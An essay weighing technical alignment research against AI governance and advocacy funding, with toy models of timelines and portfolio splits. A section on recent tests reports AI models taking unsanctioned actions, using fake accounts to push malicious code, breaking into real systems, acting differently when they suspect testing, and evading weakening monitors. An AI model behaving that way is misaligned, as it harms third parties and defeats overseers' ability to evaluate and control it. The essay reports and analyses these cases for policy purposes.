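Governance work still matters if alignment is easy, because an obedient system does what its owner wants. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) points out that a small group with sole control of aligned AGI could have far more power than any present technology gives anyone. That group might be the developer itself, so checks on customers wouldn't be enough. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) argues that the useful question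 is whether a system is "aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost". Engineers can't answer "for whom" by making the system more obedient.

Both ends of the scale therefore give governance a large role, but they call for different laws. If alignment is very hard, governments most need the ability to stop development. If it is easy, they need rules about who may use powerful systems and who controls the people in charge of them. A law meant for one situation can do harm or little good in the other. A halt of several decades would needlessly deprive people of medicines and wealth if alignment turned out to be easy, while checks on customers would not stop a misaligned system from seizing power on its own.

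### If research can decide the outcome

Research matters most between these extremes, where extra effort could turn failure into success. People who work on alignment often plan for this case even if they give it less than a 50 percent chance, because they expect their work to make little difference in the other cases. With the figures in the table, a funder who assigned the three rows probabilities of 30, 40 and 30 percent would expect research to add 1.5 percentage points to the chance of safety, and the campaign about 0.5. Nearly all the gain from research comes from the middle row, and risk compensation would reduce that gain.

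Researchers can also try to find out how hard alignment is. This may be easier than solving it, since a single clear experiment can show that a method fails. Good evidence that alignment was easy would free money for work on misuse, and good evidence that it was very hard might persuade governments to cooperate. But some methods may fail only on systems that are at least about as capable as people, in which case experiments on weaker systems would be falsely reassuring.

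### How competitive pressure changes the difficulty that matters

The difficulty of alignment and the time left affect each other. Any account of an AI takeover needs a reason why nobody stops it. In a sudden takeover, one system becomes overwhelmingly capable within weeks, and people have no time to correct it. If the takeover is instead gradual, with companies deploying flawed systems for years, we have to assume they are under strong pressure to keep going.

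The weaker the competitive pressure, the harder alignment has to be for a disaster to occur. Suppose AI systems run more and more of the economy and their faults start to show. Companies under only moderate pressure would improve their oversight after each failure, and would lose control only if these repairs eventually stopped working. Companies under intense pressure would barely attempt repairs, and could lose control of systems they could have fixed. Governance work that reduces the pressure therefore makes a given level of technical difficulty less dangerous.

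A harder alignment problem isn't always more dangerous. If small repairs work even on the most capable systems, people can correct mistakes as they go. If repairs never work, early failures may be so obvious that governments stop development while the systems are still weak. The most dangerous case may be in between, where repairs work on today's systems, people gain confidence and hand over more control, and then the repairs fail on a system too powerful to stop.

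A problem in the bottom row of the grid might therefore make incentives easier to change without any campaign, but only if it caused failures large enough to frighten people and small enough to survive. A system that could hide its faults until it was powerful would not fail visibly in time to warn people.

### The case for putting technical work first

Policy is unlikely to stop AI permanently, since treaties expire and governments change. Unless humanity gives up AGI for good, someone will eventually have to align it. On this view, governance work affects when that happens and who does it, but technical work has to supply the solution.

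Yudkowsky argued more harshly in 2022 that nobody had a plan for the technical problem, so people were turning to problems that looked more solvable, for example by writing governance papers that politicians would ignore. He said that those who understood the difficulty stayed quiet because they had nothing to propose, which left the field to people who didn't understand it. He thought it was politically unrealistic to win the support of the major governments, and that good governance could at best leave the world better placed to use a technical miracle if one arrived.

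Some people with this outlook add that a real solution would need little enforcement. They argue that the people running the leading companies want to make a lot of money and stay alive, so they would switch methods if researchers could prove that one way of building AGI was safe and the current way was fatal. In their view, researchers who couldn't prove this wouldn't have a solution.

This is plausible for the first company to build AGI but much less so for every later developer, and a single developer that ignored the solution could cause a disaster. The United States took decades to adopt some available safety measures for its nuclear weapons, even though accidents put its own people at risk. A government that took over AI development during an international crisis might also skip a slow safety measure, or suspect the outsiders offering it of trying to sabotage the project.

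Although alignment must eventually be solved, the next dollar could still do more good in governance work than in technical research. If a campaign delays dangerous systems by a year, every alignment researcher gets another year to work, which could contribute more to the solution than hiring one more researcher now.

Yudkowsky's remark about people choosing easier problems is fair, but it applies to technical researchers too. MIRI has complained that most alignment research avoids the core difficulties or assumes them away. A funder could therefore ask whether a project in either field would help with those difficulties if it succeeded.

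Within about a year he had changed his judgement of the politics and was publicly calling for a moratorium, and MIRI was preparing to put policy first. No government has agreed to a halt since then, so his earlier pessimism about the politics may still prove correct. He remained pessimistic about technical work, and he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, came to think that people should find ways to make themselves smarter before attempting alignment. Critics reply that this could take many decades, so the halt would have to last as long. The technical-first argument is strong here, because a halt that ends before anyone has a solution only postpones the disaster.

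### Modest efforts on several fronts

Holden Karnofsky prefers a playbook of separate efforts to a single plan that must go right at every step. His four efforts are alignment research, standards and monitoring, a careful company among the leading developers, and better security against theft. He thinks each helps a little if it goes fairly well and a lot if it goes very well. He also thinks there is a nontrivial chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field hardly grows, though not a good enough chance to relax.

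Small successes could matter. One convincing demonstration that a model was hiding its intentions could strengthen the case for standards. Even a vague voluntary standard could make a company spend more on alignment to avoid bad publicity, and governments might later copy it into law. A few skilled security specialists could make a model take several months to steal.

If each of the four efforts had an independent 20 percent chance of being enough by itself, the chance that at least one would be enough would be 59 percent. If all four had to succeed, each would need about an 88 percent chance to reach the same 59 percent. The first calculation is optimistic, because the efforts aren't independent. If alignment is very hard, the research will probably fail, the careful company won't know how to build a safe system, and good security will keep a dangerous model from being stolen but won't make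 it safe.

Events since have partly supported Karnofsky. Companies wrote voluntary frameworks and legislators then required companies to publish them, much as he had hoped, but the promise to pause didn't last. His confidence in careful companies deserves some scrutiny because his wife, as he disclosed, is a co-founder and the president of Anthropic.

A funder who can't tell which row of the grid is right would do well to look for work that helps in every row. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that slowing a race does this, because racing makes developers careless about both misalignment and misuse. They call such measures "uniform improvements" and give risk assessments by outsiders and liability for harm as other possible examples.

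Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are less sure about alignment research. Training a model on human feedback makes it more helpful and easier to direct, which could also make it more useful to a criminal or a dictator. Another technique changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal representations, and anyone who gains control of the model could use that technique to give it new goals. They conclude that many current alignment techniques plausibly reduce the risk of misalignment by increasing the risk of misuse. They make an exception for research on robustness, which aims to keep a model's behaviour stable when someone tries to trick it, and they also recommend methods of AI control.

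This is a good reason to look closely at which alignment projects to fund, but it doesn't show that the average project is harmful. A technique could slightly increase misuse and still greatly reduce the risk of a takeover. Some ways of ending a race also have drawbacks. A single national project would end the domestic race but leave a few officials in control of the only powerful system. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see a similar tradeoff in publishing model weights, which spreads power more widely but gives more people the chance to misuse it.

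### What recent tests suggest about the difficulty

In 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of the 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. It used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Newer models behaved more acceptably, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was better training or awareness of being tested.

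All such results are harder to interpret when models can tell they are being tested. Suppose a model suspects a test in 95 percent of scenarios and breaks the rules in 3 percent of all scenarios (these figures are invented). It might break the rules only when it doesn't suspect a test, which would mean breaking them in 60 percent of those scenarios. It might also break them 3 percent of the time whatever it suspects. The score would be the same in both cases, so a developer can't tell from the score alone which kind of model they have built.

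Monitoring after release could help settle the matter. A developer can have another AI system read a model's actions and written reasoning and stop the model before it does harm. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes this as typical practice. However, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

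Anthropic has raised its rating of the risk from misaligned actions by its models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk to be very low in October 2025. By August 2026 the company rated it "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may be aware of evaluations more often than the company believes. Its argument starts from the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and its later claims rely on the alignment assessment and on safeguards. As models improve, the first claim will become harder to defend, and the argument will depend more on the later ones.

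METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report's section on misalignment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly brief and based only on the company's internal version of the report. If they are right, there will be less reason to think the risk is low as models become more capable, unless alignment and safeguards improve too.

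Overall, the evidence counts against the view that alignment happens by default, since the best-funded developers still release models that sometimes do serious things nobody asked for. It is much weaker evidence about whether the problem is moderately or extremely hard, because we would expect newer models to behave better whether fixes will keep working or will stop working once systems become much more capable.

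Outside scrutiny has already improved this evidence. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real systems, and found three. While gathering material to share with METR, the company discovered a set of transcripts it had missed, which contained a fourth case. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. Rules that require companies to open their records to outsiders could therefore help researchers learn how hard alignment is.

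### How short timelines affect both kinds of work

Slow projects, whether technical or political, lose value when time is short. A new theory of how neural networks form goals might take a decade to produce anything usable. Legislation can take nearly as long. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Act's requirements for high-risk systems will now take effect in December 2027 at the earliest.

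Let $m$ be the number of years within which dangerous AI is as likely as not to arrive, and assume that the chance of its arriving is the same in every year that it hasn't yet done so. A project that takes $L$ years is then ready in time with probability

$$2^{-L/m}$$

The table applies this to five invented projects.

| Project | Years needed | Chance of being ready if $m$ is 10 | Chance of being ready if $m$ is 3 |
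|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap safeguard for existing models | 0.5 | 97% | 89% |
| National law | 3 | 81% | 50% |
| Long research programme | 8 | 57% | 16% |
| International treaty | 10 | 50% | 10% |
| New academic field | 15 | 35% | 3% |

Shorter timelines favour the quicker projects in both fields. The cheap safeguard becomes more valuable relative to the treaty, and so does the national law relative to the long research programme. Someone who says that short timelines favour one field over the other is probably comparing a fast project in that field with a slow one in the other.

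AI may soon change these delays, because it can speed up research much more easily than legislation. Suppose AI doubles the pace of both capability research and alignment research. With $m$ at 3, there would then be a 50 percent chance of dangerous systems within a year and a half, and the research programme would take four years. The programme's chance of being ready in time would still be 16 percent, but the law's chance would fall from 50 to 25 percent. If AI sped up capability research more than alignment research, perhaps because progress in capabilities is easier to measure, both chances would fall.

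Some acceleration is already under way. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that Anthropic is developing its systems twice as quickly as last year. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research by July. Outsiders can't examine the evidence properly, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the grounds that it might help other developers go faster.

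Short timelines also make delay more valuable, because a law can give slow research programmes time to finish. Suppose $m$ is still 3, and a law that takes three years to pass would then postpone dangerous AI by five years. If the law were certain to pass, the eight-year research programme's chance of finishing in time would rise from 16 to 50 percent. If the law had only a 10 percent chance of passing, the programme's chance would rise to 19 percent.

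Legislators with little time also have to act on less evidence. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that a rule based on too little evidence can be useless or counterproductive, but waiting for strong evidence may mean the rule comes too late. A possible compromise is to agree on good practice now and turn it into law later. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) takes this approach. AISI thinks capabilities have outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk. It wants to work out better practices with the companies. These might later inform formal standards, but AISI isn't trying to make them compulsory. If turning them into binding rules would take three years, someone who expects dangerous systems within two years should count only the improvements that companies will make voluntarily.

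## Where would the next dollar or the next person do most good?

Funders have to choose projects before anyone knows how hard alignment is, but they can check where money and people already go. This is useful because earlier funders have probably already funded the best opportunities in a crowded field.

### Where the money and the people go

In a 2025 review for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Dickens concluded that technical safety research gets far more money than policy work, and that within policy, research gets far more than advocacy. According to the review's summary, implementation (turning ideas into legal clauses and persuading officials to adopt them) gets less than a tenth as much funding as all research. The figure is a quick estimate. Dickens had three months and no background in policy, and admits making no serious attempt to measure how much money goes to each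 kind of work.

In 2025 Jason Green-Lowe, who ran an advocacy group called the Center for AI Policy, counted the researchers and advocates at organisations working on American AI governance. The count relied on job titles from the organisations' websites, with some help from LinkedIn. A "policy analyst" counted as a researcher and a "government relations associate" as an advocate. The totals were 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or 3.6 researchers for every advocate. Green-Lowe estimated that the ratio would still be nearly three to one after allowing for the small amount of advocacy that many researchers do. Green-Lowe had a stake in the result, since most of the big safety funders had turned the Center down. Even so, the method is simple enough for anyone to repeat, and people were still citing the ratio in mid-2026.

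A worldwide headcount from September 2025 gives about 600 full-time people in technical safety and 500 in non-technical work, up from about 300 and 100 in 2022. Governance work has grown much faster, but the 500 include 50 people at the European AI Office and many academics, and only about 80 worked at organisations classed as advocacy. The technical figure is probably too low. It includes only 15 safety researchers at OpenAI, and it lists 10 technical staff at one academic centre where a member reported 18.

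Funding has since jumped. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), updated on 1 November, covers 13 funders whose figures add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion expected for 2026. Many of these figures are guesses, and some money is counted twice because it passes through two funders. One foundation, Coefficient Giving, accounts for $1 billion of the 2026 total, more than half, but that money is for catastrophic risks in general.

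Manifund doesn't divide the total between technical and governance work. Coefficient says that in 2025 it committed $351 million to technical safety, security and building up the field, and it has since given Redwood Research more than $70 million over two years. Some of the new money is for governance, though. The Astralis Foundation, which hopes to reach about $100 million this year, funds international cooperation in Asia and governance work in Europe.

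Many leaders in the field would put more resources into governance. In February 2026, 58 people due to attend a small meeting on existential risk each chose up to three fields that they thought most needed significantly more resources. They most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. Technical safety research came tenth out of 14, chosen by 15 percent. Respondents also leaned slightly towards spending less on the risk of misaligned AI taking over, though almost entirely because of those who expected AGI after 2032.

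The people surveyed were not typical experts. One critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of views, and had circulated memos promoting some of the priorities that were then included in the survey. The question was also about where to add resources, so someone who considered research vital but already well funded would have left it off the list.

### Has election money made advocacy crowded?

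Most of these counts predate the political spending of 2026. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI campaign groups on both sides spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats. Leading the Future, the network that opposes strict regulation, has raised $80.8 million, according to the newsletter Citation Needed. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a non-profit tied to three campaign groups, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). That gift is about 65 times what the Center for AI Safety's political arm spent on lobbying in all of 2025. Safety groups were still far behind the industry in fundraising after the second quarter, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*.

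So advocacy as a whole is less short of money than it was when Dickens and Green-Lowe were writing, but much of the new money went to the primaries. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on them, including $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores. Other tallies for that race are as high as $27 million.

If we assume that a full-time advocate costs $200,000 a year, the roughly $15 million that Public First spent on Bores would have paid about 75 advocates for a year, more than Green-Lowe found in the whole country. Public First could hardly have hired that many good people at once, but the comparison suggests that election campaigns have become crowded while drafting laws and briefing officials have not. Sledge notes that Anthropic barred the use of its gift in elections, so some of the gift may still go to drafting and briefing.

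Tax law helps keep the gap open. American charities may lobby only a little and may not campaign in elections, while gifts to groups that can lobby freely aren't deductible. Suppose a donor with an income of $5 million gives $1 million to a research charity. Under the 2026 rules, $975,000 of the gift is deductible at 35 percent, so it costs the donor about $659,000 after tax. For the same cost, the donor could give an advocacy group only $659,000, and the group would have to do about 1.5 times as much good per dollar to match the charity. Donors should account for this difference, though advocacy could easily make it up if it is as neglected as Dickens thinks.

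### The case that political will is the bottleneck

Some advocates go further and claim that political will, not research, now limits safety. They point to measures that companies know about but don't use. The highest score SaferAI has given any company for risk management is 35 percent, for Anthropic. A company that adopted the industry's best existing practice on every point would score 59 percent. Buck Shlegeris has similarly said that about 40 measures, none of them very hard, would probably remove much of the problem, but he has become far more pessimistic about how many of them companies will adopt.

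Ryan Greenblatt's estimates suggest that a stronger will to act on safety could lower the risk of an AI takeover. He puts that risk at about 45 percent if only a few worried employees at each company are pushing for safety, and at about 19 percent under a strong international agreement.

The advocates say officials lack this will mostly because nobody has explained the danger to them. By mid-2026 about 40 members of Congress, or 7 percent, had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control. Of 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI, about 7 percent mentioned something like loss of control, and fewer than 1 percent mentioned extinction or anything comparable. AI may soon do much of the research, but people will still have to persuade each other. The advocates conclude that American governance work should have at least as many advocates as researchers, and perhaps three times as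 many. One of them runs a think tank that does this kind of work and asks readers to discount the argument accordingly.

The evidence supports part of this. Adopting practices already in use at other companies would raise Anthropic's score on SaferAI's scale from 35 to 59 percent, a large gain that requires no new research. The other 41 points depend on practices that no company has adopted, some of which may still need to be invented. Shlegeris's list may also apply only to AI of roughly human ability. Greenblatt has raised his estimate of the risk under an agreement from 7 to 19 percent, and part of an agreement's benefit comes from giving technical researchers more time.

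The number of members of Congress who have spoken publicly has doubled about every five and a half months, and at that rate all 535 would have done so by spring 2028. This trend is hard to interpret because it would look the same whether the news or advocates were causing it. Advocates are remarkably effective if they are causing the increase, but extra ones add little if the news is causing it. Legislators also give up almost nothing by making a public remark.

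Nor does the ratio of researchers to advocates prove that advocates are scarce. Green-Lowe compares the field to a building site with one carpenter and five surveyors, where the sensible thing is to hand a surveyor a hammer. Suppose the output of governance work is proportional to $A^{a}R^{r}$, where $A$ is the number of advocates, $R$ the number of governance researchers, and $a$ and $r$ measure how much each matters. One more advocate then adds

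$$\frac{a}{r}\times\frac{R}{A}$$

times as much as one more researcher. With Green-Lowe's totals, $R/A$ is 3.6. If the two matter equally, an extra advocate is worth 3.6 extra researchers. If research matters four times as much, the advocate is worth only 0.9. It might matter that much more, because advocates in every country can use the same finished report, whereas a survey helps the carpenters on only one site.

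The advocates want certain kinds of technical research. In every presentation to policymakers, the one with the think tank uses the same experiments, in which AI agents in a simulation turned against the companies they worked for. The advocates have much less use for another fifty-page paper on policy options. In practice, their argument counts more against policy research that no official reads than against alignment research.

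### A neglected field can still be a bad buy

A field may be small because earlier funders looked at it and saw little hope. Dickens gives three replies to this objection. Alignment researchers can say with some confidence that they are nowhere near a solution, but it is less clear how far away good regulation is. The public favours regulation even where Congress and the president don't. And California's SB 1047 failed only because of a veto.

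The first reply is rather weak, since not knowing how hard something is doesn't make it likely to be easy. The second has held up better. Dickens thought the 2026 elections might well produce a friendlier Congress, and they did. But the law California passed a year after SB 1047 left out most of what companies had objected to, so SB 1047's near-win is evidence that safety bills can pass, not that expensive ones can.

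Ten-minute doorstep conversations, one of the best-tested methods of persuasion, shift attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. A single half-hour meeting with a minister's adviser probably does no better, so advocates have to return many times and get other people to repeat the message. Still, one person can sometimes achieve a lot. An employee of the campaign group ControlAI persuaded a cross-party group of Canadian members of parliament to sign a statement on superintelligence, and parliamentary hearings followed, though hearings don't bind anyone.

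Advocacy can also do harm. Dickens replies that no policy passes unless somebody argues for it, so advocates must take the risk eventually, and waiting makes sense only if later advocacy would be safer. Dickens found that peaceful protests increased public support, contrary to what many people expect, and found some evidence that violent ones backfire. Dickens infers that milder kinds of advocacy are probably safe too, but concedes that there is no direct evidence for this, and is troubled that some people worth listening to think advocacy backfires by default.

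Dickens thinks some advocacy has already backfired, because telling the world how important AI would be encouraged others to build it. The proposed remedy is to stress AI's danger rather than its importance. This is sensible but hard to do, because a military leader who hears that AI could overpower humanity also learns that it is powerful. Specific requests, such as asking for a test before release, seem less likely to start a race than general warnings.

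Safety groups can't match the industry's lobbying money or its access to officials. Eleven large technology companies spent more than $105 million on US federal lobbying in 2025, across all subjects. In Brussels, 84 of the European Commission's 97 senior meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry and 12 were with civil society.

But the 2026 elections suggest that political spending achieves less than donors hoped. White (2026) reports in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that cryptocurrency and AI groups together spent $250 million, and that most of the money in races where it could have made a difference backed losers. Even Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working, according to Stan. This is a reason to expect less effect from election spending, whether it comes from the industry or from supporters of AI safety. It is weak evidence about lobbying over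 the wording of a bill, which few voters follow.

On the technical side, companies pay for safety research that helps them sell products, so some projects can get almost no funding even though the total is large. Manifund describes a small fund for research on corrigibility, which means making an AI system accept correction and shutdown. In its first round, the fund had more than 100 applicants and gave $132,000 to eight of them. Most of the proposals may have been poor, but a funder who finds a good one among those rejected may do more good by giving it $20,000 than by giving another $20,000 to a congressional campaign, whichever field does more good per dollar on average.

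### Two people and two tasks

What one person should do depends on who else is available. Suppose a safety test does good only once someone briefs the officials who could require it, so each finished proposal needs one test and one briefing. Mira, an engineer who used to work for a legislator, can produce 9 tests or 12 briefings a year. Tom, a lobbyist who can program a little, can produce 3 tests or 9 briefings a year.

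Mira is better at both tasks, but she gives up 1.3 briefings for each test she builds, while Tom gives up 3. Mira therefore has a comparative advantage in tests, and Tom in briefings.

| Arrangement | Tests | Briefings | Finished proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mira briefs, Tom builds tests | 3 | 12 | 3 |
| Each does both, working alone | 7.4 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| Mira builds tests, Tom briefs | 9 | 9 | 9 |

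Mira should spend all her time on tests, even though an hour of her briefing is worth more than an hour of Tom's. If she gave a tenth of her time to briefings and Tom changed nothing, they would finish 8.1 proposals instead of 9.

Now suppose other people have already built hundreds of good tests that no official has heard of. Each briefing then completes a proposal, so both of them should brief officials, and together they complete 21 proposals a year. People who call political will the bottleneck believe the world is more like this. If they are right, even some excellent engineers should be talking to officials.

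Applicants rarely know who would take the job if they turned it down, but they can ask the employer how strong the next candidate is. This is often the most useful thing to learn before accepting an offer.

### Fit, switching and access

The next dollar and the next person may do most good in different fields. People at the February meeting broadly agreed that AI safety was limited by a shortage of talent, not money. In advocacy, however, the shortage may be of jobs. A British lobbyist with five or six years' experience reported seeing only one or two suitable openings in six to twelve months of looking. This is one person's experience, but if it is typical, donors should fund more advocacy posts, and a good engineer who would only be competing for the existing ones should stay in research.

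Switching fields takes time, and time may be short. Suppose someone needs $c$ years to retrain and produces nothing useful meanwhile, and that their work stops mattering after $T$ years. If the new job is worth $r$ times as much per year as the old one, switching pays when

$$r>\frac{T}{T-c}$$

To make up for a year of retraining, the new job has to be 11 percent better if ten years are left, and 50 percent better if three are left. The median respondent in the February survey gave an even chance of AGI by 2033, about seven years away, which would make the threshold 17 percent. Personal fit often makes a much larger difference than that. A researcher who dreads meeting strangers might be half as good at advocacy as someone who enjoys it, and no likely difference between the fields would make up for that.

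Part-time advocacy often achieves little, because someone who spends a few hours a week on it gets less practice and knows fewer people in government than someone who does it full-time. Green-Lowe suggests that researchers who think they influence policy ask themselves which officials they have spoken to this month, and what those officials agreed to do.

People outside the leading companies can't change how those companies train their models, and can test unreleased models only with permission. Most governance work doesn't require that access. Outsiders can draft sample legal clauses, brief officials and check whether the danger thresholds in companies' safety policies make sense. They can also respond to public consultations. Few submissions cover catastrophic risk, so another one that does will stand out.

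Technical researchers outside the companies can also do useful work by studying models whose weights are public, building demonstrations, and packaging known safeguards so that smaller developers can install them. By mid-2026, for example, nobody had released a ready-made version of constitutional classifiers, the filters Anthropic had described more than a year earlier, so each company's small safety team had to build its own.

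Access matters most for testing whether safeguards work on the strongest models. Someone who wants to do that would probably do best working at a developer, a government institute or an evaluator such as METR. Access may increase, as Manifund reports that the Survival and Flourishing Fund is offering a prize of $5 million to $20 million to get frontier developers to start inspecting each other under independent supervision.

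### Splitting a portfolio when malleability is uncertain

A donor with $10,000 has no need to split it, because a gift that small won't change which project looks best. In the earlier example, $100 million of research added 3.6 percentage points to the chance of safety, while governance work added 7.4 points if incentives were malleable and 1.8 if they weren't. A small donor who accepted those figures should give everything to governance if the chance that incentives are malleable is above about 32 percent, and to research if it is lower.

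Large funders should often split their money, because each field offers less as it fills up. Suppose research gets $400 million a year and governance work $100 million, and a funder has another $100 million to give. If incentives can be moved, doubling the money for governance does as much good as doubling the money for research. If they can't, governance money does nothing. Let $p$ be the chance that they can be moved, and let $T$ and $G$ be the final totals for research and governance. The funder then maximises

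$$\ln T+p\ln G$$

which means bringing $G$ as close as possible to $pT$.

| Chance that incentives can be moved | To governance | To research |
|---|---|---|
| 20% or less | $0 | $100 million |
| 25% | $20 million | $80 million |
| 33% | $50 million | $50 million |
| 40% | $71 million | $29 million |
| 50% or more | $100 million | $0 |

All the figures are invented, but they illustrate how a moderate disagreement can change a funding decision. A funder who puts the chance at 20 percent and one who puts it at 50 percent would spend their money on entirely different things.

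The split also depends on what others give. If somebody else put $100 million into governance first, the funder at 33 percent should switch from an even split to giving everything to research. That could easily happen now that election money and new foundations are arriving quickly, so large funders would do well to tell each other their plans. The model also leaves out how each field helps the other. If a law is worth little without good tests to put in it, the funder should give something to both fields.

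Within governance, Leicht recommends funding a range of approaches that won't all fail together. Employees of AI companies are about to become very rich as their employers go public, and many want to spend money on policy, but Washington has only a handful of safety groups able to take it. Those groups have mostly committed themselves to the same allies and tactics. Leicht wants separate organisations that can speak to security hawks, free-market conservatives and populists in their own terms, partly because opponents find it harder to attack many groups than one. Leicht also thinks that giving more money to the same group soon brings diminishing returns, because once a group has enough to make politicians care about the issue, extra money mostly goes into trying to win elections, which is much harder.

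Better information about how far incentives can be changed would be very valuable. In the example, a funder at 33 percent who could learn the truth before giving would do about 50 percent more good, and should be willing to pay up to about $39 million of the $100 million to learn it. Funders can't buy certainty, but they can buy some evidence cheaply. An advocacy group that can't visit every legislator at once could choose the order at random, then compare what the legislators visited early and late say, sponsor and vote for. Funders could also tell each group in advance what results they expect and how they will measure them. Green-Lowe complains that the Center for AI Policy's donors never did this.

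Events will provide more evidence about whether incentives can be changed. Suppose a law that costs AI companies a good deal has a 60 percent chance of passing by the end of 2027 if incentives can be changed, and a 15 percent chance if they can't. A funder who now puts the chance that they can at 33 percent should raise it to 67 percent if the law passes and lower it to 19 percent if it doesn't. Either change would move the funder's entire portfolio to one field. The funder should raise the estimate less if the law passes only because of a frightening accident, since that would show little about what advocates can do.

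Evidence about research can also shift the split. If companies adopted several safeguards developed by outsiders without being legally required to, even though the safeguards slowed them down, research would deserve a larger share. If companies ignored even the safeguards that were easy to adopt, the funder should move money towards people trying to make them mandatory.

All this is a reason to hold some money back until the evidence arrives. But Leicht points out that a political organisation needs time to build a reputation, hire trusted people and test its messages, so a donor who waits for proof that Congress can be persuaded may find no group ready to use the money. A reasonable compromise is to give new groups enough to start now and make larger grants depend on results.
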